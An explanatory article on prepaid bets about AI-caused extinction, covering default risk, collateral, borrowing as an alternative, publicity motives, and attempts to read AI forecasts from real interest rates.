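Unlike most borrowers, a pessimist who is sure of doom doesn't expect to need money after the loan falls due, and so has an incentive to spend the optimist's money and all other savings before then. If the pessimist does this and humanity survives, the pessimist will be judgment-proof, meaning too poor for a creditor to collect anything even after winning in court. iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* notes that in prepaid bets generally, the pessimist presumably plans to spend the money at once because it will be useless later. In *Betting on bad futures*, a discussion of Jones's proposal on the forum LessWrong, one commenter concluded that an optimist who understood this would never lend the money. Another thought that believing in doom next year was itself evidence that a person couldn't be trusted with a loan.

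Making the pessimist put the repayment in escrow would secure it, but would also defeat the purpose of the bet by leaving the pessimist with less to spend before the end. Suppose a pessimist with €30,000 in savings takes Grilo's terms and puts €20,000 in escrow. With Grilo's €10,000 added, the pessimist has €20,000 to spend, instead of the €30,000 available without the bet. Yudkowsky put this objection to Colbourn, and several people repeated it in the comments on Grilo's post. One of them told Colbourn that he would do better to give his own money to PauseAI than to lock up twice as much so that someone else would give it.

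The same problem arises with other amounts. If the pessimist could otherwise spend the collateral, the bet leaves them more to spend now only if the collateral is worth less than the optimist's payment. Grilo could therefore have secured at most his original €10,000, and would have had to trust the pessimist to pay the second €10,000.

This is hardest on pessimists who are certain of doom, and Colbourn wasn't. He gave humanity about a 50% chance of lasting more than five years and planned to keep roughly half of his money for that case. A commenter on *You can't really bet on doom* argued more generally that someone who puts doom at 95% should still plan for the other 5%, when they will want retirement savings. A moderate pessimist is therefore a safer borrower than a convinced one, but the optimist also disagrees with them less.

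Even convinced pessimists may not spend everything. *You can't really bet on doom* cites research in which people who learned that they would die soon changed their spending surprisingly little, apart from medical bills. The comparison is imperfect because dying people can still leave money to their families, which isn't an option for someone who expects extinction. But Caplan wrote in 2026 that he had never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. He thought this showed that they didn't take their own view seriously. It should also reassure him as a creditor of two AI pessimists, since people without large debts are better able to repay him.

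### Attempts to secure repayment

A house looks like the best collateral because its owner can borrow against it and still live in it. One reader of Jones's post objected that people could raise just as much by selling their possessions and spending the proceeds. Gwern replied that someone who mortgages a house gets the money and keeps a place to live. Another reader suggested buying remote land with a large balloon mortgage, on which the borrower repays the principal only at the end. If civilisation collapses before then, the borrower keeps the land and no bank collects the debt.

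Colbourn offered to sell a rental house he owned if he lost a large bet, and one commenter on Grilo's post was interested in betting up to $10,000 if a building secured the debt. But Colbourn had heard from someone who had consulted a lawyer that a court probably wouldn't enforce such a contract. Apart from the law on wagers, a private loan secured on a house may have to comply with mortgage rules, and a lender who doubles the money in five years is charging almost 15% a year, which some places might treat as usury. A rental house also has less of the advantage Gwern described, because Colbourn didn't live in it and could have sold it and given the proceeds to PauseAI.

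A smart contract, a program that holds cryptocurrency and releases it under fixed conditions, could pay the optimist automatically, without going through the courts. Colbourn held much of his wealth in cryptocurrency, but he thought that both sides would have to trust the program and that it would need far more collateral than the debt in case the market fell. To cover €20,000 even if prices halved, he would have had to lock up €40,000 to direct €10,000 to PauseAI.

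Paying a charity instead of the pessimist doesn't secure the repayment, but it gives people who only want cash to enjoy before the end no reason to take part. Grilo said that Colbourn's altruistic motive made him more confident of repayment, and that the payment felt like the donations he was already making, which also helped him justify it to his family. But the money goes to the charity immediately, so Colbourn must find the whole repayment elsewhere. One commenter asked why Colbourn didn't give PauseAI €10,000 of his own money. If he couldn't afford to, Grilo ought to worry about whether Colbourn could pay twice as much in 2028.

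An altruist also has a reason to default that a selfish borrower lacks. If humanity is still alive in January 2028 but AI looks more dangerous than ever, Colbourn may think €20,000 would do more good funding a campaign to stop it than repaying Grilo. One commenter thought it would be "crazy" for a convinced pessimist not to spend the money on preventing doom and deal with any damage to their reputation later. Grilo had considered this, but he expected the risk to look much the same in 2028 as in 2024, and so expected Colbourn to repay him.

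Colbourn answered the same worry by appealing to honour. He wrote that planning to default would suit only "an immoral sociopath with no concern for the social opprobrium". He added that he would have rejected the idea even if he had put the probability of doom above 90%, because he blamed the danger from AI on people who exploit common resources for short-term gain. He said he valued his reputation more than the sums he was betting, though he accepted that strangers couldn't be expected to take his word for it. Reputation has one advantage over savings as security for a doom bet, because a pessimist can't easily use it up in advance and it has value if the world survives and the debt falls due.

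Colbourn also appeared able to pay. While negotiating publicly with Grilo, he estimated about a 5% chance that his net worth in 2027 would be below $500,000, leaving aside any upheaval caused by AI. But he held little cash, and much of his wealth was in start-ups and cryptocurrency. He is the pessimist in three of the four bets and owes both Grilo and bruce money in January 2028, so a crash in his investments could leave both unpaid.

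Someone who is old or seriously ill could accept a prepaid doom bet without believing in doom, because they don't expect to be alive when the debt falls due. Caplan's and Grilo's terms both try to prevent this by making heirs responsible for the debt. But heirs who didn't sign the agreement will normally owe nothing beyond what they inherit, and a pessimist who has spent everything leaves no estate.

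bruce chose the gift deed in the hope of making the promise easier to enforce. In English law, a deed can bind someone to a promise even if they receive nothing in return, so the parties don't need to call their agreement a bet. bruce, who is not a lawyer, warned that the template guaranteed nothing and that it was the easiest option available rather than the strongest. No deed can extract money from a judgment-proof debtor either. The more useful protection may be the schedule, because the July 2026 instalment alone returns 62.5% of the original $5,000 and gives bruce an early sign of whether the rest will come. It was the first repayment to fall due on any of the four bets, but neither bruce nor Colbourn appears to have said publicly whether Colbourn paid it.

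## What these bets reveal about disagreement over AI risk

People who ask for doom bets usually want to find out what the other side really believes. Losing a bet costs money, so the odds someone accepts should reflect what they think. This works reasonably well for ordinary bets. If Anna stakes $1,000 at even odds on rain tomorrow, she presumably puts the chance of rain at 50% or more.

That inference relies on four premises: Anna loses money if she is wrong, her decision depends on how likely she thinks rain is, she has no cheaper way to get the same payoff, and she gains nothing from the bet except the money. Learning anything from a refusal requires a fifth premise, that anyone who expected rain would want the bet. In a prepaid doom bet, a pessimist who loses and repays does lose money, but the other four premises are all doubtful.

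### What the odds measure

Whether an optimist should accept a prepaid bet depends only on the chance of survival multiplied by the chance of repayment. On Grilo's terms, that product had to be at least 60%. An optimist who refuses might think survival 99% likely but repayment less than 61% likely, while one who accepts might be much more worried about AI, putting survival at only 65%, but be almost sure of being repaid.

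Grilo's bet with Colbourn shows only that he expected to receive at least 60% of what Colbourn would owe. Both the bet and his alternative, a stock fund, would benefit him only if he survived, so the chance of survival cancels out when the two are compared. The bet would have made just as much financial sense if he had thought extinction quite likely. Readers know that he thought the risk was low only because he wrote down his estimate.

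Hanson's 2007 objection to Yudkowsky's gold payments applies to all such bets. He feared they would "just recover interest rates", the rates at which people trade resources on one date for resources on another. Those rates reflect both how much people prefer to have things sooner and whether they expect promises to be kept, and he thought the two effects were very hard to separate. Yudkowsky suggested a market might still be interesting if its participants were thinking about superintelligence, but Hanson replied that nobody could make them think about any particular topic. Yudkowsky later conceded the point.

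Ten years later, both sides of the first AI doom bet knew all this. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan wrote that real interest rates above 5.5%, which would make the bet a poor deal for him, were highly unlikely but still "vastly more likely" than Yudkowsky's doomsday. He would have offered the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he couldn't collect after a nuclear war or an asteroid strike either, so his terms include no separate estimate of the danger from AI.

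### A pessimist can borrow instead

A pessimist who wants money before doom can take out a loan instead of betting, and doom would cancel either debt. Let *q* be the pessimist's probability of doom, *B* the amount due under the bet if humanity survives, and *L* the amount due on a loan that provides the same money up front. The expected repayments are (1 − *q*)*B* and (1 − *q*)*L*. Both include the factor 1 − *q*, so the pessimist should choose the smaller debt, however likely doom is.

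Colbourn's debt to Grilo grows by about 21% a year above inflation. In the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn said he could borrow against his cryptocurrency at a nominal rate of about 10% a year. At that rate, a loan of €10,000 would have grown to about €14,200 by January 2028. If prices rise by 3% a year, he will owe Grilo about €22,300. He warned the loan rate might rise above 15%, but even at a constant 15% he would have owed only €16,700. One commenter said the bet was bad by Colbourn's own standards and that the market for it was really the market for four-year personal loans.

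The comparison is a little unfair to the bet, because a crypto lender holds collateral it can sell if prices fall, whereas Grilo lent on trust. An unsecured bank loan would be a closer match, but Colbourn said banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income.

The terms of a bet give some information about a pessimist's beliefs if the pessimist has no access to credit. If Colbourn had cared only about the money, and had valued a euro equally in 2024 and 2028, he would have needed to put the probability of doom at 50% or more to accept. Grilo reckoned that Colbourn was close to that point and expected to lose little or nothing on average. But Colbourn had other reasons to want the money early. He thought a donation to PauseAI was worth far more than twice as much now as in 2028. He also expected his investments to more than double if humanity survived, and an investor that confident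 might borrow at 21% even without fearing AI.

### The bet as a public signal

Colbourn also hoped that the bet would attract attention, as a private loan would not, and persuade others to take the danger seriously. He agreed with a commenter that his major motivation was signalling, or "putting my money where my mouth is". He thought a smaller sum would have had less effect because Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made a small bet. He would also have preferred an opponent who dismissed his concerns entirely, such as an effective accelerationist (someone who wants AI developed as fast as possible), to a fellow effective altruist like Grilo. His later opponent, Caplan, scoffs at the idea of extinction by AI and was closer to what he wanted.

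If humanity survives, the bet will cost Colbourn about €8,000 more than a loan would have, assuming he could have borrowed at 10% throughout. He may have considered that a fair price for the publicity. One commenter objected that people who expect to lose money on a bet but hope to make it up in publicity for their cause shouldn't present the bet as a judgment about the facts. As a more extreme example, the commenter cited the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who bet that Bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days and conceded. Another commenter agreed that signalling makes bets worse evidence of what people believe. Colbourn answered that he didn't expect to lose money, given a 50% chance of never having to repay and the returns he hoped for.

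The objection is right that we can't infer a bettor's probability of doom from the odds. A campaigner who values publicity at €8,000 might accept the same terms whether they put the chance of doom at 30% or 90%. The bet is still some evidence of sincerity, because few people would spend that much to publicise a danger they didn't believe in. A public bettor also risks looking foolish if the date passes without a disaster. As with the debt, a pessimist faces this embarrassment only if humanity survives.

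Optimists also get side benefits from these bets. Caplan has a perfect record in public bets, and each new one adds to a reputation he values. Yudkowsky joked about this in the terms of their bet, which required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to save the world.

### Pessimists who don't borrow

Caplan argues that sincere pessimists would borrow massively, and an example from the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish illustrates his reasoning. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and can borrow at 0% expects to repay only $5 of every $10 borrowed. Such a person should want to borrow at any rate below 100%.

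Most pessimists expect doom to be less likely or further off, and pay more than 0%. Suppose a borrower values money equally now and later, and repays everything at the end. Borrowing at a real rate *i* for *T* years is then worthwhile only if

(1 − *q*)(1 + *i*)^*T* < 1

| Real interest rate | Chance of doom needed, 5-year loan | Chance of doom needed, 10-year loan |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 18% |
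| 5% | 22% | 39% |
| 10% | 38% | 61% |
| 20% | 60% | 84% |

Someone who puts doom at 20% within ten years is very worried by most standards, but has no reason to take a ten-year loan at 5%. At most, they should save a little less. Caplan's argument works only against people who think doom is both likely and soon.

Even those people shouldn't necessarily borrow much, because extra spending brings less and less benefit. Suppose a person earns €50,000 both this year and next, sees a 50% chance that the world ends in between, and gains the same amount of well-being from each doubling of yearly spending. With an interest-free loan, their best plan is to borrow about €16,700, which lets them spend €66,700 this year and leaves €33,300 for next year. At 20% interest, the best loan is about €11,100. If they borrowed everything the bank would allow, they would have a 50% chance of being destitute.

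Lenders also limit how much people can borrow. They look at a borrower's income and usually want monthly payments from the start, so the payments on a large loan consume much of the money it was supposed to free up. Some pessimists object on principle. In the 2007 discussion, one participant said he would be uncomfortable taking a loan he never expected to repay unless the lender understood why. Another replied that a bank with its own forecast of deflation wouldn't warn its mortgage customers. Other pessimists don't want the money. One researcher with short timelines rejected doom bets because only a very large sum would have helped with the work.

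Still, people who expect to die early often change their plans. Chow and colleagues cite a study of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness, in which people who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. A few papers also found that people who thought nuclear war more likely during the Cold War saved less, though Chow and colleagues consider that evidence weak. These findings suggest looking at people's pensions and education before their debts when judging whether they expect to die early. Caplan could reasonably ask why someone who is 90% confident that everyone will be dead by 2030 still pays as much as possible into a pension.

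### Interest rates as a collective bet

Individual bets are small and few, but millions of people decide every day how much to save and borrow. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose using the resulting interest rates to forecast AI. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either belief should reduce the supply of savings and push up real interest rates. In its simplest form the relationship is

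*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how heavily people discount the future (including for the chance of death), *g* is the growth rate, and *σ* measures how much they want to keep their spending steady over time. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, raising growth from 2% to 30% a year raises the interest rate from 3% to 31%.

In their earlier post, the three economists used a well-known forecast in a fuller version of this model. The forecast gave transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact like the industrial revolution's, a 2% to 4% chance of arriving each year. They assumed a 15% chance that such AI would kill everyone and an 85% chance that it would raise growth to 30%. The model produced a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI. A 50% chance of arrival by 2032 would have added 6.5 points. The actual US rate at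 the end of 2022 was 1.6%, so they concluded that investors were decisively rejecting timelines of less than ten years.

Their model also shows why interest rates can't settle a dispute about doom. Raising the chance that transformative AI would be deadly from 0% to 100% increased the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. A low rate is therefore evidence against both extinction and explosive growth, but a high rate would give little indication of which to expect.

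Real interest rates have since risen. In March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year rate at 2.75%, which he called the highest in 20 to 25 years but far below what investors would demand if they expected transformative AI soon (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). By August it was around 3% (Robertson, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, 2026). The 10-year real rate, also 1.6% at the end of 2022, was 2.92% on 16 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin*, 2026).

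In the model, a rise of 1.1 points in the 30-year rate corresponds to a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. The rate has risen since 2022, but the investors and analysts Robertson spoke to mostly gave reasons other than growing belief in transformative AI. Large technology companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August to pay for AI, double the total for all of 2025, and governments were running large deficits. Companies that borrow to build data centres expect to have customers, and their borrowing raises rates even if nobody fears extinction.

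Economists have also found that interest rates fell around news about AI, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, studied four estimates of the natural rate, the real rate that should prevail once temporary disturbances have passed. Many such estimates had risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but the four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points across the three-day windows around AI news. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined 30 major model releases up to December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected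 general AI sooner.

On the simplest interpretation, an average release made investors expect slower growth in consumption, or cut their yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. The extreme outcome could be extinction or an economy so abundant that nobody needs savings, and we can't tell which from bond prices. It would be odd if faster AI progress made investors less worried about extinction, so economists have looked for other explanations. Caleb Maresca's model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), allows for differences between households, and its risk-free rate falls to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. Andrews and Farboodi mention another possibility, that good news about AI improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer.

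The pattern may depend on which releases are included. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of proprietary models but rose by a similar amount around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Across both kinds of release, the cumulative effect was hard to distinguish from zero.

Sudden doom would be especially hard to see in bond prices. Someone who thinks rates are too low can bet on a rise by selling government bonds short, but the trade pays only if other investors change their minds before AI kills everyone. Chow and colleagues respond that explaining low rates this way requires both a very fast takeover and a lot of doubt about how well markets work. They add that a pessimist can still gain by borrowing, however doom comes. But sudden doom would then affect the market rate only through pessimists saving less or borrowing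 more, and few of them have enough money or credit to move it.

### Bets that both sides can collect

The two sides could instead bet on something that will be settled within a year or two, while both expect to be alive. Default is less likely over a short period, and the stakes can be held in escrow because the pessimist isn't betting to get money to spend before a catastrophe. The forecaster David Manheim, for example, has taken one side of a $2,000 bet on whether US unemployment in 2027 will stay below 8%. Others have suggested betting on the number of deaths AI causes.

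It is hard to find an event that divides optimists from pessimists. Suppose they agree that some AI failure is 60% likely by 2028 if the world is heading for doom and 40% likely if it isn't. If the failure happens, a pessimist who started at 50% should move to 60%, and an optimist who started at 1% should move to about 1.5%. One of them wins money, but they still disagree about doom as much as before. The 2026 growth bet is limited in a similar way, because explosive growth would show that AI is powerful, which many optimists about doom already believe.

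Some pessimists have suggested betting that policies that would make survival more likely will be adopted, such as a US moratorium on new data centres or an agreement between the United States and China. They would then win in the worlds where they are most likely to live long enough to use the money. Others doubt that the winnings would be worth most in those worlds. Money might matter little if the policy worked so well that safe AI made everything cheap, and campaigners might need it more if the policy narrowly failed. A bet on a moratorium would also give whoever took the other side a financial incentive to help block it.

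Even if the suggestion is right, the price is hard to interpret. Take a pessimist who thinks a moratorium has a 10% chance of passing and values money only if they survive. They put their chance of survival at 80% if the moratorium passes and 30% if it doesn't. A contract that pays $1 if the moratorium passes is worth up to 23 cents to them, which other traders might mistake for a forecast of 23%. Someone who knew the pessimist's actual forecast could use the price to work out the ratio between the two survival probabilities, but not the probabilities themselves. A pessimist who put survival at 8% with a moratorium and 3% without one would pay the same 23 cents.
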